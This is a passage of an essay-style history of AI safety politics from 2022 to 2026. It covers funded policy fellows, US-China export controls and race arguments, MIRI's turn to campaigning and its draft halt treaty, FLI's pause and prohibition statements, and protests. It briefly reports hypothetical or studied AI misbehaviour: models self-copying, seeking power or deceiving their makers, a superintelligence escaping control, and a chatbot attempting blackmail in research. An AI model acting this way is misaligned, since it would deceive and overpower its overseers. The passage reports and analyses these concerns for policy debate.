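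Stretton's description was also too simple, since Open Philanthropy was a charity and not an AI company. But it had funded OpenAI, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky was by then married to Anthropic's president. Voters could reasonably want to know about these ties when a fellow helped draft rules for those companies.

Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship and published the sums, so Lazzaro went too far in calling the influence covert, although few people outside the field would have known to look for the grant pages. The sums were small by Washington's standards. By Lazzaro's figures, five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the fellowship's budget for that year. But a fellow who works in a senator's office every day may have more effect than a visiting lobbyist.

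Critics of the network in Politico's reports feared that talk of distant dangers would distract Congress from rules that would restrain AI companies now. Blumenthal's plan for licences does not fit this concern well, because licensing would restrain the companies directly, though it could also protect large companies from smaller competitors. Congress passed no general law on advanced AI that year, so there was no final decision to trace to the fellows. The reports could show who paid the fellows and which offices they joined, but not what each one wrote, whose mind they changed, or what the senators would have done without them.

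In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to draft the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. The order required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of safety tests. RAND defended its role by saying that officials had asked for its analysis, which is an ordinary part of its work. Open Philanthropy's second gift to RAND came in the same month as the order, so it is very unlikely to have paid for the drafting, but the April gift might have.

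In this case the funded experts were at least close to the drafting of an actual rule, and the rule matched ideas that people in the field had discussed for years. Hibbard, for example, had proposed a computing threshold in 2003. But the White House had its own reasons to want information about powerful AI, and Matheny and Buchanan had the experience to advise it regardless of who paid for their research. The evidence supports the claim that the grants helped put people with these concerns in a position to advise officials who wanted a rule quickly. It does not show that officials would otherwise have written a weaker one. However, the reports gave opponents a list of names, donors and employers, which they later used to accuse the whole field of coordination.

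## All of humanity or a lead for the democracies: the dispute over China

By the time ten countries agreed at Bletchley, without China, to cooperate on testing AI models, the United States had been trying for a year to hold Chinese AI back. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained that American officials were once content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but that in technologies such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

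People with ties to AI safety had done some of the groundwork. The Georgetown think tank CSET had mapped the chip supply chain and found that a few companies, nearly all in the United States and allied countries, made the equipment everyone else needed. Saif Khan, who wrote much of this research, later worked at the White House. Sullivan's speech was an awkward result for Open Philanthropy, which had hoped CSET would make officials less eager for superiority.

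The controls appealed to people worried about advanced AI because they could slow Chinese developers down. They also let governments restrict a physical input to a technology that the Singularity Institute had expected to be mostly software. But they are hard to reconcile with the cosmopolitan commitment to all of humanity, because they applied to hospitals in China as well as to its army.

### The case for a lead

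Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for an American lead in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He had worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and then for the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about its security. He later founded an AI investment fund that managed over $1.5 billion, according to a course page from Aalborg University.

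In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on geopolitics, Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence could defeat everyone else. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would overcome even nuclear weapons, because swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage them. He also argues that a dictator with this power could rule forever, since robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

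Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead by stopping for six months at the most dangerous stage to check that it could trust its systems. If it were only two months ahead, fear of the Chinese government would push it to continue without pausing. He considered a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see how much it could gain by cheating.

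Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar policy in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), an essay mostly about how AI could cure diseases and end poverty. An "entente", or coalition of democracies, would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and deny its adversaries the equipment to keep up. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his proposal that the coalition seek "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Amodei hoped that even the coalition's adversaries would eventually prefer this offer to competing.

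In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as OpenAI's best public one, Amodei argued that export controls had become even more important, because they could determine whether one bloc or two had the most powerful AI. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by the democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He wanted to arm democracies "carefully and within limits", since AI needs so few operators that a government could turn it against its own people. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his limit was that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their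 autocratic adversaries.

According to Freethink's *How AI is being drafted for a digital cold war*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has also argued for clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and for more spending on infrastructure, so that "democratic AI" would keep its lead over "authoritarian AI".

None of these men claims that Americans matter more than Chinese people. Amodei wrote that Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI and "have no voice" in what it does. Aschenbrenner said he believed in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and wanted to preserve institutions that can correct their own mistakes. Both see the national lead as a means of benefiting humanity as a whole.

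This is a serious answer, because a permanent dictatorship would be the worst possible outcome for anyone who wants AI to serve everybody. But under the entente, a farmer in Sichuan would get the benefits only after his government gave up competing, and a neutral country only after it supported the coalition's strategy. The commitment to equal treatment becomes a promise about what the winner will do afterwards. Amodei and Altman, who recommend the policy, also run companies that gain when their Chinese rivals are short of chips.

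### The case against racing

Haydn Belfield, the Cambridge researcher who had studied activism by AI researchers, warned in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that well-meaning people sometimes join races that do not exist. He gave two examples. Leo Szilard and other physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. In 1942 Germany gave up trying to build one quickly, but the Allies did not establish this until late 1944, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, then left the project. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at RAND, worked on plans for nuclear war, believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty.

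Belfield wanted people worried about AI to check whether a rival was racing before they joined in. His advice is good, but two cases in which people wrongly feared that a rival was racing don't show how often such fears are wrong. The fear would have been correct after 1945, when the Soviet Union was racing to build its own bomb.

Others objected to how people in AI safety wrote about China. In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, wrote in its newsletter that China had tried to keep its access to chips by smuggling, buying chips just below the legal limit and investing in its own industry. An AI safety researcher complained to the centre that no single "China" had done all this. He said that smugglers, companies and ministries had acted for their own reasons, and that Google probably worried more about Microsoft's supply of chips than about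 Alibaba's. He thought that treating two countries as two players made people think in terms of us and them, and he connected this to Yudkowsky's old warning about politics, which had kept rationalists away from government.

One reader replied that American military and space programmes had bought many of the first computer chips and that Taiwan's government had provided half the start-up money for TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips. These examples weaken his complaint, because they show that governments can steer an industry even if they do not run it. But the researcher was right that a phrase such as "China is catching up" obscures who would control the result.

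*Against Aschenbrenner* makes the stronger claim that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the dangerous world it describes. It borrows the political scientist Nathan Sears's distinction between treating a threat as a danger to the nation, which calls for military strength and deterrence, and treating it as a danger to humanity, which calls for common action. Sears argued that governments failed to remove the great dangers of the twentieth century because the national view kept prevailing. If American officials announce that the leader in AI will be able to disable everyone else's nuclear weapons, Chinese officials have a strong reason to hurry, and their hurry then confirms the American fear.

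Some evidence supports the American half of this loop. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, without showing that Beijing had such a programme. The evidence for the Chinese half is weaker. The Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it was trying to make its own chips years before the export controls. American policy therefore did not start these efforts, though it may have made them more urgent.

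In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests", regardless of one's views on ethics or geopolitics. He argued that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, so the country that won the race would be the first to lose control. He thought the United States and China should each stop their own companies from building one, out of the same self-interest that leads each to regulate drugs and aircraft. In another post, he described a safety community split into two camps, one of which believes that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own company or country should therefore build it. The Singularity Institute had been founded on the same reasoning, except that a small group of careful programmers, rather than a country, would build the superintelligence.

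Some scientists tried to show that cooperation was possible. In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, brought Western and Chinese scientists together in England for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing the following March, the participants agreed on "red lines" under which no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help anyone make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers. In Venice that September, they called AI safety a global public good and asked governments to prepare jointly for emergencies and pay for research on verification. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

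The dialogues show that concern about losing control of AI is not purely Western, but they show much less about what the Chinese government would accept. Critics of the government in China run risks that Bengio does not, so the Chinese scientists who take part are probably those whose views officials can tolerate. This may make them better messengers to the government, but it also makes their statements poor evidence of independent opinion.

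### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump's officials went further in 2026, while also tightening the restrictions on chips. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It also announced a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

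Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, explained the purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them. The Venice scientists had asked for something similar, though it is unclear whether either government was following their advice.

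Five days later the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting AI supply chains from "hostile actors". The declaration did not name China, as Tseng (2026) reported in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form exclusive groups. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

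The San Francisco group looks like Amodei's entente without the requirement that members be democracies. It includes two undemocratic states, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and Amodei himself lists undemocratic countries with large data centres among the dangers. Mao's reply shows that a spokeswoman for a one-party state could use the cosmopolitan language of Asilomar without committing her government to anything.

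Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The report added that Bessent did not think competition would affect the agreement. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

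### Is China racing?

Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could catch up in the race to superintelligence "if and when" its government woke up, though he did not claim that it was already racing. He thought Chinese factories could already make good enough chips, and that a Huawei chip gave only two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's equivalent. In a decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought Chinese spies could steal any algorithms that China's researchers lacked.

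Much of this forecast has held up. DeepSeek's founder has said he is aiming for human-level AI, and both Amodei and Trump now rank China second only to the United States. The Chinese government's intentions are less clear. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for spreading AI through the economy and did not make superintelligence the goal. Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could legally buy, because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind.

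A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two years would surely buy the best chips available, while one preparing for a contest over decades might refuse them to avoid depending on a rival. The evidence fits the second description better. Chinese companies are racing, but a secret crash programme by the state remains a guess, so Belfield's advice to keep checking is more useful than confidence either way.

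### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner's argument for a lead depends on the leader's willingness to slow down, yet he also argues that a lead of a few months might be enough to win everything. If so, a six-month pause could lose everything. He thinks the temptation to gain such a lead would make the Chinese government break a treaty, but an American president considering a pause would be just as tempted to keep going.

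A more practical difficulty is that the lead is held by companies that compete with one another. If Anthropic were two months behind OpenAI, a two-year American lead over China would give OpenAI no time to spare. To use the lead for safety, all the leading companies would have to slow down together, either by agreement or because the government made them. Amodei seems to have accepted this when he called for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, which suggests that he, at least, meant the lead to be used for safety.

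Trump and his officials have described the lead differently. Bessent said that "we must stay ahead" and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This is strong evidence against the plan as originally imagined, because the government that now has the lead does not intend to use it to buy time. A later president might, if they took office before the lead ran out.

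### Could governments verify an agreement?

Amodei says he is sceptical of most kinds of international cooperation on AI. He makes an exception for biological weapons, because even dictators do not want terrorists to have them, and cites the existing treaties as a precedent. The precedent is poor, because the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to detect it.

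AI may be easier to inspect than biology, at least for now. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can make the chips. MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 therefore relies on counting and monitoring chips. Supporters of export controls use the same facts to argue that the United States can keep chips out of China. But tracking good enough to make the controls work could also help verify a treaty, and without such tracking the American lead is less secure than it looks.

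So far tracking has worked only in part. Smugglers have moved banned chips into China, and the rule of November 2026 was needed because Chinese companies could rent abroad what they could not buy at home. A treaty would have an advantage over the controls because the Chinese government would have accepted inspections and would not be helping its companies evade them. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so even with inspections, any limit on chips would need frequent tightening.

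The military understanding from Shenzhen is much harder to check. An inspector can count chips in a building but cannot easily see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government had explained how compliance would be monitored, and that they still had to decide which operations were "major". The agreement may still be useful, since it gives officers in both countries a reason to object to a fully automatic weapon, but it is little evidence of whether the two governments could enforce a limit on AI itself.

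### Whose values would an AI carry?

Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2003 that there was "nothing to fight over", but Amodei and Aschenbrenner think there is a great deal to fight over. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese models commonly either refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 or repeat the official line. This is good evidence that a government can shape what an AI tells its users, and that it matters to a billion people which government does.

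It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because training a chatbot to avoid a subject is much easier than giving a far more capable system lasting goals. Developers in both countries still cannot confirm what goals their models have, and if they never learn how, it will hardly matter which country wins. Some supporters of the race have begun to worry about this. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. On 22 November 2026, as Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people.

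If developers learn to control such systems, Amodei's concerns about China and about democracies both become much more pressing. A president with perfectly obedient machines would need far fewer willing soldiers and officials than any president before. Xi and Trump both say they want humans to stay in control of AI, but a dictator commanding an army of robots would also meet that condition.

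## From research to public campaigning, 2022 to 2026

MIRI reversed its view of the state more completely than any other organisation in this history. In 2001 Yudkowsky had rejected both regulation and relinquishment. By the time Amodei and Aschenbrenner published their 2024 essays, which argued that the democracies should reach superintelligence first, MIRI wanted nobody to reach it, and Yudkowsky was asking governments to halt the technology everywhere.

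### How MIRI lost hope in research

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment, and in 2017 it added a second programme that relied more on engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI describes the next two years as "chasing what scraps of hope remained". In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On 1 April 2022 he announced a strategy of "death with dignity", which meant improving humanity's odds even if they stayed close to zero. Because it was April Fools' Day, readers argued about how serious he was.

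MIRI did not immediately turn to governments in response to this pessimism. Yudkowsky had argued since 2006 that halting a technology tends to require unanimity, which he also thought hopeless. He changed his mind about halting AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the public began to discuss AI seriously. In February 2023 he gave the podcast Bankless a long interview, and on 29 March *Time* published his call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected "every single member of the human species" to die, a line that Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes.

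The article was Time's most visited page for a week. MIRI's staff had not expected so many people without technical training to react sensibly. Later that year Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, attended a Senate forum. Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster.

In January 2024 Bourgon published a new strategy that would probably put policy and communication ahead of research. MIRI would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood it far better and could keep it away from careless or malicious people. He explained that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope that persuasion could work. In a poll the previous autumn, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that human-level AI would arrive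 in nine years. Bourgon thought political efforts were "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

If governments would not agree to a halt, Bourgon wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. It is easier to persuade officials to support this than a moratorium, because even an official who puts the risk at 1% could want the ability to stop.

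One colleague dissented in the same document, arguing that MIRI's real advantage was in research and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and scientific advisers would do more good than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. One supporter outside MIRI wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge could do political work. This was a fair worry, since MIRI had recruited for two decades through essays on probability and decision theory. A harsher critic predicted that MIRI would win little influence and discourage people from technical research.

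### The book and the draft agreement

MIRI started a technical governance programme in 2024 to study how a halt to AI development could work. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued for one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers.

The book's argument begins with how companies make modern AI. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's answers score well, rather than writing it line by line, and they cannot read its goals from the numbers. Training a system towards one goal can also give it a different one. For example, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect a superintelligence to want something strange, to have no use for people, and to win any conflict with them. They also think developers cannot learn to prevent this by trial and error, because the first serious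 failure would kill everyone.

Most AI researchers would accept the description of training, but many dispute the last step. They argue that developers will get years of practice on weaker systems and can use those systems to help control stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method's success on an AI too weak to escape is poor evidence that it will work on one that can. This resembles Yudkowsky's old disagreement with Hibbard over speed, but he now draws the opposite political conclusion. In 2003 he ignored governments because he thought a careful team could get there first through a sudden jump. He now thinks governments are needed because a sudden jump is still possible and he no longer believes any team could do it safely.

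In November 2025 the governance team published a draft international agreement. Its main terms are:

- The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that agree to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.
- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need official oversight.
- Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could monitor it.
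- Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- Members could act against a country that went ahead anyway, starting with measures such as trade restrictions and, in the last resort, disabling its facilities.

People could keep using existing models. But the limit is a tenth of the threshold at which European law presumes a systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, so no company could legally train a new model on the scale of the current leading ones.

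Much of this resembles the rule Hibbard proposed in 2003. MIRI's draft is stricter, but it avoids one of Yudkowsky's objections to Hibbard's rule. Hibbard wanted developers to convince officials that an AI had the right values. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would mostly have to count chips and operations, which they could learn to do without understanding alignment.

The ban on research would be much harder to enforce. The draft includes it because better methods would let people build dangerous systems with less computing power. But inspectors cannot count ideas, and a government that tried to police them would need intrusive powers over scientists. The team conceded that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it did not yet exist.

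### What MIRI dropped and what it kept

MIRI has given up the plan for a small, careful group to build superintelligence before anyone else, along with the beliefs that speed makes people safer and that governments can only get in the way. It still fears extinction, and its cosmopolitan commitment is arguably clearer than before, because the draft agreement allows no country or company to go ahead.

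The utopian hope has changed little. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. He reported that Yudkowsky and Soares wanted humanity to use a halt to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading minds into computers, and then have "smarter (trans)humans" work out alignment. Yudkowsky evidently still believed, as he had in 2008, that only smarter minds could keep humanity safe for good, and he saw a halt as a safer way to reach a transhuman future.

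Several readers found this part of the plan hard to accept. One argued that even a kind person could destroy everyone else by accident after being uploaded and left to run for what felt like millions of years. Others thought uploading was decades away and a poor reason to choose one policy over another. The plan is also a political problem, because many voters who would support a ban on superintelligence would be alarmed to learn what the ban's earliest advocates hope to do afterwards.

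MIRI's ideals barely changed while its policy reversed, so the ideals alone cannot explain either position. MIRI justified its positions by what it thought was technically possible and whom it thought it could persuade. Money is a weaker explanation, because although MIRI received about $20 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, which helped pay for the new staff, it spent the next two years looking for research directions rather than lobbying.

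### The pause letter and the call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute moved towards campaigning at about the same time. On 22 March 2023 it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* reports that more than 30,000 people signed. Elon Musk, who founded a rival to OpenAI the same year, was among them. Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought six months was far too short.

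No leading laboratory paused AI training as the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had asked. But the letter was a break from the institute's earlier statements on advanced AI, which had demanded little. In May the Center for AI Safety returned to that approach with a single sentence saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

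The institute released its own statement on 22 October 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI*. The 30-word statement, printed in full in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The organisers wanted Bannon and Beck to sign to help reach Donald Trump's supporters.

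Stuart Russell, another signatory, said this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That description understates the practical effect, which would be a ban of unknown length, because nobody yet knows how to meet the scientific condition. Public consent is a separate condition, so voters could refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. Neither Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition nor the Asilomar principles gave ordinary people that power, which the humanist commitment seems to require.

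The statement does not specify how anyone would measure consent, or in which countries. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complained in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (2025) that AI developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK". He said that the institute had asked, though its poll was of American adults.

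### The pro-human coalition

In January 2026 the institute gathered about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel to agree on a broader platform. The agenda, *Keep The Future Human* (2026), dates the meeting to 26–28 January and lists participants from unions, churches, the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety. Unlike at Asilomar, the organisers invited nobody from the industry. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's programme on the future, told Nguyen that companies' size and money always came to dominate such events (*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, 2026).

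Aguirre gave Nguyen a more revealing explanation. He said the institute's former colleagues now ran large companies that were racing each other, and the American government, the one body that could have restrained them, had decided to back them. On this account, the institute turned to the public because private persuasion had failed, and its ideals had little to do with the timing.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) appeared on 4 March and has 33 principles. (TAG24 reported 34, which matches a draft that listed one of them twice.) The principles include an earlier call to prohibit superintelligence, along with new demands for off-switches, safety tests for chatbots like those for drugs, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Many of the others deal with children, jobs, monopolies and addiction, which the first AI safety organisations had seldom discussed.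 According to the declaration's website, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed it, including Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who went on to run Microsoft's AI division.

Every position had the support of at least 94% of those at the meeting. As at Asilomar, the organisers had chosen who attended. They also tested the principles in a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Of these, 80% preferred AI with humans in charge and strong oversight, 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI, and 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proved it safe. Those choices are easy to make in a survey, because voters give up nothing by making them. The Seismic Foundation, a marketing group concerned with AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction lowest among its worries about AI.

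The institute could also afford to advertise. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had given it digital coins worth about $665 million on paper. Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute planned to spend up to $8 million on a campaign called "Protect What's Human", starting in five states. Of that, $1.2 million went to advertisements aimed at North Carolina legislators, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). A later assembly in Washington drew more than 650 people, according to the institute. As a charity, the institute cannot support candidates, so other groups did the electoral spending.

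Campaigners also paid people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that the institute had funded 30 projects by makers of online videos and other content. ControlAI, a British campaign group, had attracted just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator brought it 1.6 million. View counts do not show whether viewers agreed. Hank Green, whose science channel ran an episode that ControlAI sponsored, said he leaned towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill everyone.

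### Pro-human and transhuman

In the declaration's preamble, the Future of Life Institute complained that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Hans Moravec advocated replacing humanity, but a much larger group has advocated altering it, including Max More, Bostrom and the leaders of MIRI, who still hope to enhance human minds. MIRI and the Foresight Institute, an old ally of the Extropians, nevertheless took part in the New Orleans meeting. Ray Kurzweil had endorsed the Asilomar principles only nine years earlier.

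The two movements also disagree about artificial minds. The Transhumanist Declaration extends moral concern to them, while the pro-human signatories would deny every AI legal personhood and say that nobody should design an AI that deserves it. The signatories thus allow that a machine could deserve personhood, but treat this as a reason not to build one. They keep some of the utopian hope, promising "unprecedented health and prosperity" from tools that people control, but do not mention ending death or leaving Earth.

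This is a narrower form of humanism than the one the Extropians expressed. The Congress of Christian Leaders would be unlikely to share More's objection to religious authority, and Bannon is a nationalist. The signatories agree that authority should not pass to machines, but they do not need to agree on whether it belongs to God, the nation or humanity as a whole.

The cosmopolitan commitment weakened more. The Asilomar principles referred to all humanity, but the new declaration calls for AI's benefits to be "shared broadly" without saying whether that includes other countries. A separate group, Humans First, shows how an American coalition can move away from that commitment. It met in a New York church hall in March 2026 as an alliance of left and right, then relaunched a month later as a conservative organisation fighting for "an America First AI policy", according to the Washington Examiner's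 *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The Future of Life Institute still asks visitors to its website to help ensure that AI "benefits all of us".

### Protest and the argument over credibility

Smaller groups organised street protests. PauseAI, which began in 2023, holds lawful protests and forbids civil disobedience. Some members wanted to go further and formed Stop AI in 2024, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). One of them, Guido Reichstadter, left Stop AI in August 2025 after internal disputes. In March 2026 another group, Stop the AI Race, rallied outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, where Soares was among the speakers. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. The group demanded that each company's chief executive promise to pause if all the others did.

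On 10 April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the existential risk from AI. He had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

People in the field disagree about whether campaigning on this scale came too late or should not have happened at all. Transformer argues that the AI safety community deliberately kept the public out for years, and left a gap for industry lobbyists and angry populists to fill. In a survey of 17 prominent figures in the field about two years earlier, the most common complaints were that the community argued too theoretically and was too insular. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, said that if people worried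 about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that Congress would act on AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies would decide how.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and a vague public sympathy for regulation, and that a clumsy mass movement could waste both. He also expects a movement that takes up everyone's grievances to drop the issue of extinction, because it is easier to rally people around limits on data centres and laws to protect children.

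Some evidence supports his worry about credibility. The Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the words. Another video maker, Drew Spartz, told an audience in Berkeley that his film about a chatbot attempting blackmail had drawn few views until he put "murder" in the title, and that it then reached 10 million. He had found a basis for the word deep in Anthropic's paper, but an official who watched the film and then read the research might well trust the next warning less.

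Leicht's fear that extinction would fall off the agenda now looks less justified. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and in the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced legislation with the same aim. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, describes both in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026). He also rejects the "pacing" that Amodei had just proposed, because a slower path would still lead to superintelligence. As a campaigner, Miotti presents the bills as signs of momentum, but introducing a bill is much easier than passing one. Still, Sanders had met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's office in February, and his plans since then have not been limited to chatbots and data centres.

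### Did the early strategy speed AI up?

Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that people who set out to make AI safer did a great deal to make it more powerful. He thinks this is a worse failure than the field's insularity.

His main example is ChatGPT. In the late 2010s alignment researchers at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, worked on training AI with human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training rewards the kind they liked. The researchers wanted language models good enough to discuss human values, which gave them a safety reason to build bigger ones. Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. Other alignment researchers helped build WebGPT, a model that could search the web, partly because they hoped this would make it more honest. One member of the team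 described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

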